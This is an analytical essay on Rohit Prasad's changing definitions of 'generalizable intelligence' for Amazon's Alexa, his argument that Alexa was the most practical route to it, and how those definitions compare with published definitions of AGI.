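# Rohit Prasad's "generalizable intelligence" and Amazon's use of the term AGI

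## What Prasad meant by generalizable intelligence

In June 2022, Rohit Prasad, then head scientist of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, used the term "generalizable intelligence" (GI) for the kind of artificial intelligence he wanted Alexa to become. He defined it as an AI agent's ability to do multiple tasks, adapt quickly as its surroundings change, and learn new concepts and actions with little help from people. Prasad distinguished GI from an AI that knows everything and can do anything, and he argued that Alexa, already in millions of homes, was the most practical way to achieve GI. A year later, he was running an Amazon organization whose name included a related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI with broad abilities at or near the human level.

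### Prasad, Alexa and ambient intelligence

Prasad came to Alexa from speech engineering. His graduate research at the Illinois Institute of Technology in the late 1990s was on low bit-rate speech coding, which compresses speech for wireless transmission, according to Voicebot's *Rohit Prasad Amazon VP and Head Scientist for Alexa AI*. He then spent nearly 14 years at Raytheon BBN working on speech and voice technology, mostly for government-funded projects. He joined the Alexa team as director of machine learning in 2013, before Alexa launched, and became head scientist in 2016. Aspen Ideas' *Rohit Prasad* lists far-field speech recognition, which is recognizing the words of someone speaking from across a room, among his early work at Amazon.

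Amazon launched Alexa in 2014 as the voice assistant in the Echo, a tabletop speaker. The Echo sold well, but Alexa's understanding of language was limited. In March 2019, MIT Technology Review's *Alexa needs a robot body to escape the confines of today's AI* (2019) reported that a follow-on question or a misplaced "umm" could still confuse it. Even "What's the temperature?" is ambiguous, since the user may mean the weather, the thermostat or the oven. Prasad thought at the time that assistants would become really smart only once they had eyes and could explore the world.

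By the end of 2021, Alexa worked in more than 80 countries, and outside developers had built over 130,000 "skills" for it, which are roughly equivalent to apps. Prasad saw Alexa as part of what he called ambient intelligence, which he defined in Amazon Science's *Alexa's head scientist on conversational exploration, ambient AI* (2022) as AI embedded everywhere in a person's environment. It senses through microphones, cameras, ultrasound, depth sensors, and gauges of temperature and humidity. It acts by playing music, looking things up, buying products, or adjusting lights and thermostats. Some of this is reactive, with Alexa responding to a customer's request, and the rest is proactive. A feature called Hunches can warn a customer at 9:00 p.m. that the garage door is open if it is usually closed by then. Another, Routines, can suggest automating the lights and heating for someone who asks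 for both every morning at 7:00. The system is supposed to fade into the background when nobody needs it.

Prasad's preferred measure of how proactive Alexa was is the share of smart-home interactions it started by itself, which he put at one in four in December 2021 and more than 30% six months later. This share is weak evidence that Alexa anticipated customers' needs, because it counts Routines, which include sequences that customers programmed themselves.

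### The definition of December 2021

Prasad had been discussing general intelligence for some time before he defined it in writing. In the December 2019 podcast episode *Rohit Prasad*, Lex Fridman asked him what test would convince him that a machine was getting close to human intelligence. Prasad answered that he thought of AGI and human intelligence "all together" and that the field was "quite far from that". He favored dialogue as the test. He noted that chess and Go have fixed goals, whereas a person planning a weekend with an assistant may check the weather, change the destination, and then drop the plan for a concert.

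A year later, in an opinion piece that Slashdot excerpted as *VP and Head Scientist of Alexa at Amazon*, he argued that the field should retire the Turing test, which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its written answers from a person's. The test rewards a computer for pausing before it gives a cube root, to seem human. Prasad wanted systems that combined human-like attributes, such as common sense, with machine speed and recall. He also wanted them to complete a variety of tasks and adapt to novel situations, abilities that make up two of the three parts of his later definition.

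Prasad's first numbered list appeared in December 2021 in the Amazon Science essay *"Ambient intelligence" will accelerate advances in general AI*, whose title uses the older and more common phrase "general AI". In it he offered what he called the most pragmatic definition of "general intelligence". The definition had three parts that he said applied to every type of AI system, and he added two more for interactive systems such as Alexa. The first addition was multisensory intelligence, the ability to combine data from several kinds of sensor and to reply in several media. The second was interaction skill, the ability to hold a human-like conversation that takes account of the speaker's emotional state. He wrote that there were "multiple paths to general AI" and that each still needed years of fundamental research.

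### The definition of June 2022

On June 22, 2022, Prasad spoke in Las Vegas at re:MARS, Amazon's conference on machine learning, automation, robotics and space. His talk runs a little under 22 minutes in the recording that Amazon Web Services published. He explained what he meant by "generalizable intelligence" most fully in an interview that Amazon Science released alongside the talk. He had previously used the term "general intelligence", and he did not explain the change there.

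Prasad was speaking during a public argument about AGI. In May, the Alphabet lab DeepMind had released Gato, which O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* describes as a single model trained across all its tasks, from Space Invaders to chat. The DeepMind researcher Nando de Freitas had declared "The Game is Over!" in a post reproduced in The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*, but Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* put human-level AI decades away. In June, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Nine days before the keynote, Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that Google called the claim baseless and experts ridiculed it. Prasad mentioned neither Gato nor LaMDA in the interview.

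His two lists look alike at first sight, but hardly a phrase survived from one to the other.

| | December 2021, "general intelligence" | June 2022, "generalizable intelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| Many tasks | "learn multiple tasks jointly", as opposed to modeling each one separately | "accomplish multiple tasks" |
| Adaptation | "continually adapt to changes within a set of known tasks", with no explicit human supervision | "rapidly evolve to ever-changing environments" |
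| New learning | "learn new tasks directly by interacting with end users" | "learn new concepts and actions with minimal external human input" |
| Extra attributes for interactive AI | multisensory intelligence; interaction skills | none |

The first item became much looser. The 2021 wording required a system to learn tasks jointly, so that what it picks up from one task is available for the others. The 2022 wording required only that it accomplish multiple tasks, which a smartphone or thirty unconnected programs behind a single voice could do. Gato fits the 2021 wording well, since one model covered everything it did. Alexa, which by Prasad's count consisted of more than 30 machine-learning systems, met the 2022 wording easily and the 2021 wording only in part. It is odd that Prasad dropped shared learning from the list, because his argument still depended on it. In the same interview, he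 said that Alexa "can't just be a collection of special-purpose AI modules" and had to carry what it learned into new contexts. Perhaps he thought the word "generalizable" covered shared learning. The new wording is stricter in one small respect, since a system now has to succeed at its tasks and not merely learn them, though he named no level of success.

The adaptation requirement, by contrast, mostly became more demanding. In the 2021 essay, adapting meant only adjusting within known tasks, for example when customers start asking for songs in a new way. In 2022 the whole environment could change, and the agent had to keep up "rapidly". But Prasad left the condition about supervision out of the adaptation requirement, so an assistant that engineers retrained by hand every night might now qualify.

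The third item is harder to score. In 2021 Prasad required that new tasks be learned from end users through interaction. In 2022 he dropped that requirement and instead limited the amount of human help. An assistant that learns a new chore from a customer over a dozen sessions satisfies the earlier wording and probably fails the later one, while a language model that learns new concepts from unlabeled text does the reverse. Prasad also replaced tasks with something smaller, "concepts and actions". One of his examples was Alexa working out that terms for lighting settings can also apply to speaker settings, which is a generalization but hardly a new task.

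Prasad's examples help clarify what he meant by "external human input". When a customer cuts Alexa off and rephrases a request, the system treats the interruption as a sign that it made an error and corrects itself. Although the customer is a human supplying information, Prasad counted this as learning with little or no human involvement. On the 2019 podcast, he had said of the same mechanism that there was "no human in the loop and no labeling happening". He seems to have wanted to do without the staff who label data and inspect failures. If so, the two versions of the third item are more similar than they appear, because customers may keep teaching the system in both.

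Prasad moved sensing, one of the two extra attributes, into his account of ambient intelligence, where it is the route to GI rather than part of the goal. He dropped the other, interaction skills, from the formal definition, though he still talked in the keynote about empathy as a basis for trust. Neither list includes thresholds for how many tasks are enough, how fast counts as rapid, or how little input counts as minimal.

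In a later interview with Amazon's corporate news site, Prasad used a third name, "generalized intelligence", for AI that can "learn multiple tasks" and that keeps adapting "with limited human supervision". This description again includes learning and supervision, which were both in the 2021 wording of the first two items, but it drops the separate item about new concepts. He seems to have had a fairly stable idea (many tasks, steady adaptation, less work for annotators) and to have worded it differently each time, probably without much design behind the changes.

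### The all-capable AI and the human standard

In the June interview, Prasad said that GI does not imply an "all-knowing, all-capable, über AI" that could do any task in the world, and he called his own definition "more pragmatic". He added that humans are "the best example of generalization and the standard for AI to aspire to".

These two statements are consistent, since no human is all-knowing or all-capable either. The denial makes GI sound modest, but it rules out only a machine that would surpass every person at everything, not human-level AI. The remark about humans makes human-level AI the goal, so someone who heard only that remark would expect something very like AGI rather than the better household assistant that the denial suggests.

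One way to reconcile the three attributes with the human "standard" is to treat humans as a model of how to learn, since people generalize from little instruction and Prasad introduced them as "inspiration". But "standard" is a stronger word, and his earlier writing supports the stronger sense. In the 2021 essay, the best human capabilities were the "barometer" of general intelligence, and the 2020 opinion piece looked forward to systems that would go far beyond an ordinary person. The reading that fits most of what he said is that the three attributes were a low minimum for counting as GI, while human ability was his hope for where the work would lead. On this reading, an agent could qualify while falling well short of a person's range.

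It was also awkward for Prasad to disown the term "all-knowing". In the later interview with Amazon, he said he had entered the field because of the talking computer in *Star Trek*, which he remembered as "awesome, all-knowing, voice-activated".

### How the press read the keynote

Most of the coverage focused on a video Prasad had shown rather than on generalizable intelligence. In the video, Alexa read a child a bedtime story in the voice of his dead grandmother, which the system could imitate from less than a minute of recorded speech. *Amazon's plan for Alexa to mimic anyone's voice raises fears* (Mellor, 2022) discussed possible deepfakes and scams, and Silicon UK's *Amazon Reveals Alexa Option To Mimic Any Person's Voice* also led with the grandmother.

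Reporters who took up the definition tended to inflate it. SiliconANGLE's *At re:MARS, Amazon Alexa evolves from ambient to generalizable intelligence* (2022) repeated the three attributes correctly but introduced GI as "the stuff of science fiction". VentureBeat's report opened with the AGI debate and later explained GI as the ability to understand and learn "any intellectual task that humans can". That is a common description of AGI, and it contradicts the definition given a few paragraphs earlier in the same article, which requires an agent to handle multiple tasks but nowhere near all of them. The phrase is the reporter's, and the only words the sentence quotes from Prasad are "most practical", describing the route to GI. The article also reports, again in paraphrase, that he denied GI is a "human-like" AI, which is hard to reconcile with his use of humans as the standard. Amazon's own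 live blog of the conference added to the confusion by switching to "generalized intelligence" and describing a future in which Alexa devices "explore, learn, and act like we do".

Prasad's own words do not show that he chose "generalizable intelligence" as a rebuke to people who talked about AGI, although VentureBeat presented the keynote in the context of the AGI debate. He used the term AGI on the podcast in 2019 without objecting to it, and it appears in neither the 2021 essay nor the 2022 interview. In 2022 he preferred "generalizable intelligence", which he explicitly contrasted only with an all-capable machine. By September 2023, he was treating "generalized intelligence" and AGI as the same thing (Albergotti 2023, *Alexa, will generative AI make you more useful?*).

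## The argument that Alexa was the practical route

In his December 2021 essay for Amazon Science, Prasad called ambient intelligence "a pragmatic path to general AI". By June 2022 he was arguing that it was the most practical one. He made the case in a single short answer in the Amazon Science interview, and the essay supplies one further premise. Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. Customers keep asking more of Alexa, as a "personal assistant, advisor, and companion".
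2. A collection of special-purpose modules cannot meet these demands, even if Amazon coordinates all 30 or more of Alexa's machine-learning systems in real time.
3. Alexa therefore has to learn by itself and apply what it learns in new contexts, which is most of what Prasad meant by GI.
4. Every advance along the way makes Alexa more useful to customers at once.

Prasad concluded that ambient intelligence is the most practical route to GI. Presumably he considered it practical because a company can keep paying for years of research if the product improves along the way. But he didn't compare it with other routes in the interview, so he didn't show that it was the most practical. He relied on what Alexa could already do, so his argument depends largely on how the systems he cited worked.

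### The Alexa Teacher Model

When a customer says "can you call mom", Alexa's language-understanding software has to identify the intent (make a call) and fill in the slots (the contact is "mom"). Engineers used to train a model from scratch for each new skill, feature or language. Amazon intended the Alexa Teacher Model to be a common starting point for all of these models.

FitzGerald, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2022) described in *Alexa Teacher Model* how they first pretrained a large model on public text in 12 languages, hiding some of the words and training the model to fill them in. They converted 70% of this text to the form a speech recognizer produces, so that "7:30AM" became "seven thirty a. m.". They then continued the same training on about 50 million examples, two-thirds of them anonymized requests to Alexa.

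The resulting model had 2.3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and was too slow to answer customers. The team therefore distilled it in two steps. They trained a 170-million-parameter model to reproduce its outputs, then trained a 17-million-parameter model to reproduce the outputs of the 170-million-parameter model. They then fine-tuned the smallest model on labeled examples of intents and slots.

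Two live experiments, each in a different locale, compared the 17-million-parameter model with existing small models. An automatic measure of user dissatisfaction fell by 3.74% in one and 4.91% in the other. For requests outside the 500 most common, it fell by 10.3% and 7.5%. The new model was more than three times as large as the old ones, but a separate offline test suggested that size accounted for little of the gain.

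The larger improvement on rare requests is some evidence of generalization, since a model that had only memorized common commands would not show it. A single small model also covered nine languages, while each older model covered one. But these are modest gains on a job Alexa already did. The model still needed labeled data at the end of training and was limited to a fixed list of intents, so it could handle an unfamiliar way of asking for a song but could not learn a new kind of action. Prasad said the Alexa Teacher Model also helped with dialogue prediction, speech recognition and visual-scene understanding. That would be better evidence of generality, but the paper tested only language understanding.

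### Self-learning

Alexa's self-learning comes closer to Prasad's requirement that an agent learn with little human input. Suppose a customer asks for the band Imagine Dragons and the speech recognizer hears "play maj and dragons". Alexa replies that it cannot find this artist. Some customers give up, some ask for pop music instead, and some repeat the request more clearly and get the band. Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, built a system that learns from the customers who try again. It works through three months of anonymized logs from millions of customers:

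1. It groups a customer's requests into a session if no more than 45 seconds separate each from the next.
2. It converts each request into a structured interpretation, such as "play music, album name: Despicable Me", so that different wordings of the same request count together.
3. It marks the session as a failure if the customer cut Alexa off or gave up after an error, and otherwise as a success.
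4. It counts how often each interpretation leads to each of the others, to success and to failure, and looks for a better request to substitute.
5. It stores the original and its replacement as a pair. The next time anyone's request comes through as "play maj and dragons", Alexa looks it up and passes "play imagine dragons" to its language-understanding models.

In the fourth step, the system treats a request *t* as a possible replacement for a request *s* when

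P(success | *t*) × Σₙ Pₙ(*t* | *s*) > P(success | *s*),

where Pₙ(*t* | *s*) is the probability that a customer who starts with *s* is at *t* after *n* further requests. The left side is the probability that a session starting with *s* ends successfully with *t* as its last request. The right side is the probability that *s* succeeds right away. In the paper's small example, three customers try to play the album *Despicable Me*. Their garbled first request never succeeds by itself, but the left side for "play despicable me" comes to 2/3, so the system makes the substitution.

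Annotators judged 93.4% of a sample of 5,679 rewrites to be accurate, and in a live test lasting over two weeks the rewrites cut the rate of defective interactions by more than 30%. Some rewrites were wrong. For example, the system changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to "play carter four by lil wayne", probably because customers who could not get the newer album had settled for the older one. The system also counted silence as success, so if a customer put up with the wrong song, it would have recorded that song as correct.

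Self-learning is weaker evidence of generalization than it sounds, though. One customer's correction helps everyone who runs into the same error, but a stored pair for Imagine Dragons doesn't correct a mishearing of another band's name. Ponnusamy and colleagues also tried a neural network that could rewrite any request, including new ones. Its accuracy on the same sample was 55.2%. Amazon deployed the lookup table, which was surely the right decision for customers, but the table generalized less than the neural network.

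The table also had trouble adapting over time. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, give the example of "play theme", a common mishearing that the system learned to replace with "play team by lorde". Once the replacement worked, customers stopped rephrasing, so "play theme" began to look like a successful request. The system then dropped the replacement, the errors came back, and it had to relearn it. The 2022 version avoids this cycle by tracking which requests came from customers and which were its own rewrites, and it reduced defects by up to 31% relative to the earlier method.

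By the end of 2021 Amazon had a second kind of self-learning, which labels customer interactions automatically and uses them to retrain the language-understanding models. Unlike a lookup table, this could generalize, because retraining changes how a model handles requests that nobody has made before. When Prasad said in June 2022 that self-learning was correcting tens of millions of defects each week, he did not say how much each method contributed. The figure shows that self-learning made corrections on a large scale with little manual labeling, though they were at most a few percent of the billions of weekly interactions he reported in the same interview. It also counts every repeat of a correction, so one stored pair for a popular song might account for thousands.

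### Hunches, Routines and think-before-you-speak

Alexa started a growing share of smart-home interactions through two features, Hunches and Routines, and Amazon made both more proactive in 2021. Customers could choose to let Hunches turn off a forgotten light without asking, and Alexa began suggesting Routines, which customers previously had to create themselves.

The rise from one in four to more than 30% suggests that Alexa was doing more unprompted, but it is very weak evidence of generalization. A program can learn when one family goes to bed without learning anything it could use for another task.

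A better example in the 2021 essay is a feature that let customers teach Alexa to recognize a new sound, such as their own doorbell, from a handful of recordings. A neural network represents each sound as a point in a space where similar sounds are close together, and Alexa identifies the doorbell when a sound's point is near those of the recordings. Alexa therefore learns a new concept with minimal human input, although the concept always has to be a sound.

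The think-before-you-speak approach was still research. *Think Before You Speak* (Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained to write out the relevant common sense before it replies. In Prasad's example, a customer says on Valentine's Day that he wants to buy flowers for his wife, and Alexa uses knowledge about the occasion to suggest red roses. The generated knowledge made sense and was relevant about 85% of the time, and human judges found the replies more informative and specific than those of models that answered directly. This is promising for conversation, where an assistant cannot prepare for every topic, but the remaining 15% would lead to many odd remarks in everyday use.

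### Where the argument is weak

Even if customers want more than special-purpose modules can provide, and Alexa therefore needs something like GI, working on Alexa may not be a good way to get it. Hospitals need a cure for cancer, but running a hospital is not the most practical way to find one. Hospitals do have patients, records and a strong motive, which help with research. Prasad could have made a similar case for Alexa, because Amazon had a reason to pay for the work, millions of people to try it on, and constant feedback. The argument would then depend on whether a system learns anything general from household feedback.

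Alexa's everyday use may not teach a model very much, because people mostly ask for the same few things. At a launch event in Tokyo, an Amazon Japan manager said that customers in Japan had interacted with Alexa nearly 30 billion times in three years (*生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*, 2026). Her examples were setting alarms, checking the weather, playing music, making calls, turning on the air conditioner and turning off the lights. A model can learn almost nothing more from a billion requests to turn off the lights than from a million.

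Amazon's researchers ran into this when they trained the Alexa Teacher Model. FitzGerald and colleagues reduced the repetition in their Alexa data by keeping only the square root of each request's count, so a request that occurred 100 times appeared 10 times. They discarded the shortest requests. They also mixed in public text to keep the model from forgetting the general language it had already learned. Household data was valuable for household tasks, because the 170-million-parameter model trained partly on Alexa requests made fewer errors on those tasks than a model more than 13 times its size that was trained only on public text. But Prasad needed the data to make models more general, not just better at household tasks.

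The Amazon model that best fitted his definition learned from data outside Alexa. In August 2022, Amazon Science's *20B-parameter Alexa model sets new marks in few-shot learning* presented AlexaTM 20B, a language model with 20 billion parameters, as part of a move to "the new paradigm of generalizable intelligence". Given examples of requests to book a restaurant, play music and get the weather, it could write requests for an unfamiliar task, getting the news, in several languages. It could also summarize articles after seeing a single example. The experiments used only publicly available data, so Amazon did not need Alexa's customers to show that the model could generalize, though it had good reasons to want such a model for Alexa.

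The premise that each advance is useful at once also looks doubtful, partly because of what Prasad's own colleagues said. Two days after the keynote, Craig Saunders and Devesh Pandey of the Alexa team gave a talk at re:MARS on human-like reasoning. In Amazon Science's *reMARS revisited*, they summed up the problem as "it's much harder than it looks". They said an assistant needs "large advances in generalized AI" before it can be useful across a range of applications, because customers expect it to be consistent and accurate. They expected a step change rather than gradual improvement. If they were right, Amazon might have to do years of research before customers noticed much benefit, which the Alexa route was supposed to avoid. The gains from the Alexa Teacher Model and self-learning support Prasad's premise, but both made Alexa better at its existing job.

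### Alexa rebuilt on large language models

In September 2023 Amazon announced that it was rebuilding Alexa around a large language model. Prasad told Albergotti that this was a new model, trained on publicly available data and Amazon's own, rather than a continuation of the old ones. He described it to VentureBeat as a "decoder-only" model, the kind that predicts each word from those before it. A year earlier, Amazon had been promoting the design of AlexaTM 20B as an alternative to decoder-only models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. That design uses one network to read the input and another to write the output.

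To adapt the new model to the home, Amazon fine-tuned it to give the short replies that suit speech, connected it to thousands of devices and services, and supplied it with personal details such as a customer's favorite team or diet. Prasad gave the example of a customer who says "it's hot in here". A chatbot in a browser might suggest going to the beach, whereas Alexa should offer to lower the temperature using the room's connected thermostat.

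Amazon introduced the rebuilt assistant as Alexa+ in February 2025. Hively (2026) reported in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* that by October 2026 all Prime members could use it for free on Echo devices, tablets, a phone app and the web. It reached Japan that month, initially as a free trial version, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026). Amazon also kept the ambient vision. Amazon (2026) still used the phrase "ambient AI" for Bee, a line of devices that turn the wearer's conversations into summaries and to-do lists and can pass them to Alexa+.

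When it announced new Echo devices, Amazon (2026) said that hundreds of millions of customers were using "the new Alexa experiences", talking to Alexa two to three times as much and asking it to do more complex things. This is the best support for Prasad's premise that customers want more from Alexa, though Amazon did not say which products it was counting. But one longtime user, the German reviewer in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), turned the upgrade off after a week. He had used Alexa to switch lights, set timers and play the radio, and found that the upgrade spoiled what had worked. He is only one customer, but his complaint shows that making an assistant more general can make it less useful.

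In June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, Prasad was already citing large language models as evidence that AI was generalizing better, and the Alexa Teacher Model was one of his main examples. He also expected an assistant to act through devices and services as well as talk, which Alexa+ does. He was right that a collection of special-purpose modules would not be enough. The rebuilding therefore does not prove that he had backed the wrong technology.

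The rebuilding does count against Prasad's claim that Alexa was the practical route. Language models owe much of their generality to pretraining on large amounts of varied text, which any company with enough computing power can do without having devices in people's homes. Prasad did not say how much of the 2023 model's training data came from Alexa, so the home may have contributed more than is apparent. But in his account of how Amazon built the model, the home plays a role mainly after pretraining, when it gives a general model tools and knowledge of the customer.

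Amazon's recent case for its shopping assistant has a similar basis. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 400 million customers used the assistant in the year to October 2026. Alexa for Shopping can edit shopping lists, change delivery instructions and pause recurring orders. Its competitors include Muse, a general-purpose agent from Meta that Amazon had blocked from its store. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected customers to prefer Alexa for Shopping, citing among other advantages that it already has their purchase history, shipping address and payment details.

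## How the definition compares with definitions of AGI

Other researchers with similar ambitions mostly aimed for AGI, or for "intelligence" in general, and they disagreed about what that meant. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) sorts definitions of intelligence into two traditions. The first treats intelligence as a collection of skills, so a machine is intelligent if it does enough tasks well. The second treats it as the ability to acquire skills, including skills that nobody prepared the machine for. In Prasad's definition, "multiple tasks" belongs to the first tradition, while quick adaptation and learning with little human input belong to the second.

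### Definitions by ability

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is a much stricter standard than GI. An assistant that handles thirty household chores can do multiple tasks, but it doesn't outperform people at most paid work. The definition also doesn't require learning, so a system that could do nearly every job at release but never learned anything afterwards would count as AGI, at least until the jobs changed.

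The Charter does not specify which jobs or which humans to use for the comparison. In the Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues raised two further problems. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value, and legal or ethical reasons may keep a system from doing a job it is capable of doing. OpenAI now puts less emphasis on AGI, and its new principles are more about the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

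Morris and colleagues preferred to grade AI systems on two scales, performance and generality. Performance runs from "Emerging" (about the level of an unskilled person) through "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (90th) and "Exceptional" (99th) to "Superhuman". On the generality scale, a system is either narrow or general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Competent AGI" comes closest to most people's idea of AGI, and no public system had reached that level in September 2023.

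They listed Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant as examples of "Competent Narrow AI" and ChatGPT as an example of "Emerging AGI", which is lower on performance but higher on generality. Prasad's definition doesn't capture this difference, because it has no performance scale and its only measure of breadth is the word "multiple". The split between narrow and general may itself be too coarse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized it and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many different tasks an agent masters.

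Morris and colleagues agree with Prasad about learning. They called the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality, because developers cannot prepare a system for every use in advance. For a similar reason, Prasad thought special-purpose modules would not be enough for Alexa.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Its scoring covers ten domains from a leading psychological theory of human abilities, each worth 10%, and uses tests adapted from those designed for people. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned the full 10 points each in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 7 in on-the-spot reasoning. Both models scored zero in long-term memory storage.

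Long-term memory storage is the domain closest to GI. One of its tests is whether a system keeps applying a user's preferences and corrections over time without a reminder, which is much of what Prasad wanted Alexa to learn from customers. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubted that a system could be generally intelligent if it retained nothing between sessions, however many points it earned elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly criticizes averaging because it lets a very strong domain hide a missing one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged the problem and recommended reporting all ten scores. The criticism applies more to partial scores than to the definition itself, since a system with no long-term memory storage can't score above 90%.

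### Definitions by learning

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would work for people, dogs, robots and chatbots alike. They started from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−K(*μ*)) × V(*π*, *μ*), summed over all environments *μ* in *E*.

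- Υ(*π*) is the universal intelligence of the agent *π*. An agent is anything that chooses its next action from the history of what it has observed, done and received as reward.
- *μ* is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The reward tells the agent how well it is doing, so it also defines the goal.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
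- V(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024.

One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player notices after a few rounds and changes the guess. The formula has no separate term for learning, but an agent that can't learn will do badly in many environments because it isn't told which one it is in. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, therefore gets a very low score. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off would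 score higher, because the table is useful in almost every environment.

Universal intelligence is far broader than GI and does not use humans as a standard. Legg and Hutter were not sure that a person would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for human senses. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

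Chollet's definition is the closest to Prasad's. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and in simplified form each task contributes

(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience).

Skill is how well the system does the task after training. Generalization difficulty is how far a good solution must differ from the simplest one that would have worked in training. Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Chollet divided by priors and experience because developers can otherwise raise skill by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of training data. Under this definition, adding preprogrammed skills to an assistant does not make it more intelligent.

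Chollet also distinguished several degrees of generalization. A system with "broad generalization", or flexibility, can handle a wide category of related tasks without further human intervention, including situations its creators did not foresee. He gave household tasks as an example of such a category, and listed AI assistants among the systems that researchers were trying to make flexible. He reserved "general intelligence" for "extreme generalization", the ability to take on entirely new tasks across the range of human experience. GI sounds a lot like what he called flexibility. That reading fits Prasad's denial that he meant an all-capable AI, but it fits less well with Prasad's remark that humans are the standard.

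Prasad wanted a learner to need little human input, whereas Chollet wanted it to need little experience of any kind. A system that needs a billion unlabeled recordings to learn a new word satisfies Prasad's condition but does badly on Chollet's measure. A child who learns long division from a few hours of teaching does well on Chollet's measure but uses a lot of human input. Prasad's definition makes sense for a company that pays annotators and has plenty of data, but Chollet's is probably the better account of intelligence.

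| Definition | Breadth | Required performance | Learning after deployment | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad, GI (2022) | "Multiple tasks" | None stated | Required, with little human input | None |
| Legg and Hutter (2007) | All computable environments with limited reward | None; more reward means a higher score | No separate requirement, but it raises the score | None |
| OpenAI Charter (2018) | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Not mentioned | Yes, in words, but with no test |
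| Chollet (2019) | A chosen range of tasks | A skill level chosen for each task | Efficient learning of new tasks is what he measures | None |
| Morris and colleagues (2023) | A wide range of non-physical tasks | 50th percentile of skilled adults for "Competent AGI" | The ability to learn new skills is a prerequisite | A level for each grade, but no fixed share of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Ten cognitive domains | A well-educated adult | Long-term memory storage is worth 10% | 100% |

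GI is unusual because it explicitly requires learning but little else. The more detailed definitions also have gaps. Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark, and they hesitated to say what share of tasks a system must pass, although they expected it to be very high. A later Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), argues that existing benchmarks miss much of human cognition and lack good comparisons with people.

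### Four cases

Prasad gave no procedure for deciding whether something has GI. The judgments below are the writer's own, based on a fairly ordinary reading of his three attributes.

In 2022, Alexa easily did multiple tasks. It adapted to new wordings and common errors, but mostly within a fixed list of intents. It could also learn some new things with little help, such as the sound of a customer's doorbell, but only the kinds of things engineers had planned for. Alexa therefore had at most the beginnings of generalizable intelligence. Prasad seems to have thought so too, since he told Amazon Science only that "some of this" was already visible.

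A good language model can do multiple tasks, such as translating, writing code and answering questions, even if its weights (its parameters) are fixed after release. It also adapts within a conversation. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, the model can often play it, but it will need the rules again in the next conversation.

Whether this counts as learning a new concept depends on how long the concept has to last. Chollet's framework separates a learning system from the "skill program" it produces, a frozen version of its abilities at one moment. A model with fixed weights looks like a skill program, and he allowed such a program a working memory and some ability to adapt within a task. But he meant the separation as a measurement tool, and he noted that in real-world evaluation the whole system keeps adapting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark paper from the foundation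 Chollet co-founded, gives more credit to what a model does during use. It describes models that reason at length before answering as the first language models to show some ability to handle unfamiliar tasks. Their weights need not change while they reason.

Hendrycks and colleagues were stricter about memory. They described long context windows, which let a model take in a great deal of text at once, as a workaround for its inability to store new memories. A model can use the window to read an entire codebase, but this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated context.

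Prasad's examples favor the stricter view. Corrections to Alexa were useful because they lasted beyond the session, so customers did not have to teach it the same preference every day. Learning within a session should count as adapting to a changing environment, but not, by itself, as learning new concepts in his sense. The fixed model therefore falls short of generalizable intelligence.

It would be unfair, though, to require the weights to change. Much of Alexa's self-learning added entries to a lookup table without changing the language-understanding models. If that counts as learning, so should a language model's saving useful notes and consulting them in later conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues would object that retrieving notes is no substitute for integrated memory, but Prasad's definition doesn't specify where an agent has to keep what it learns.

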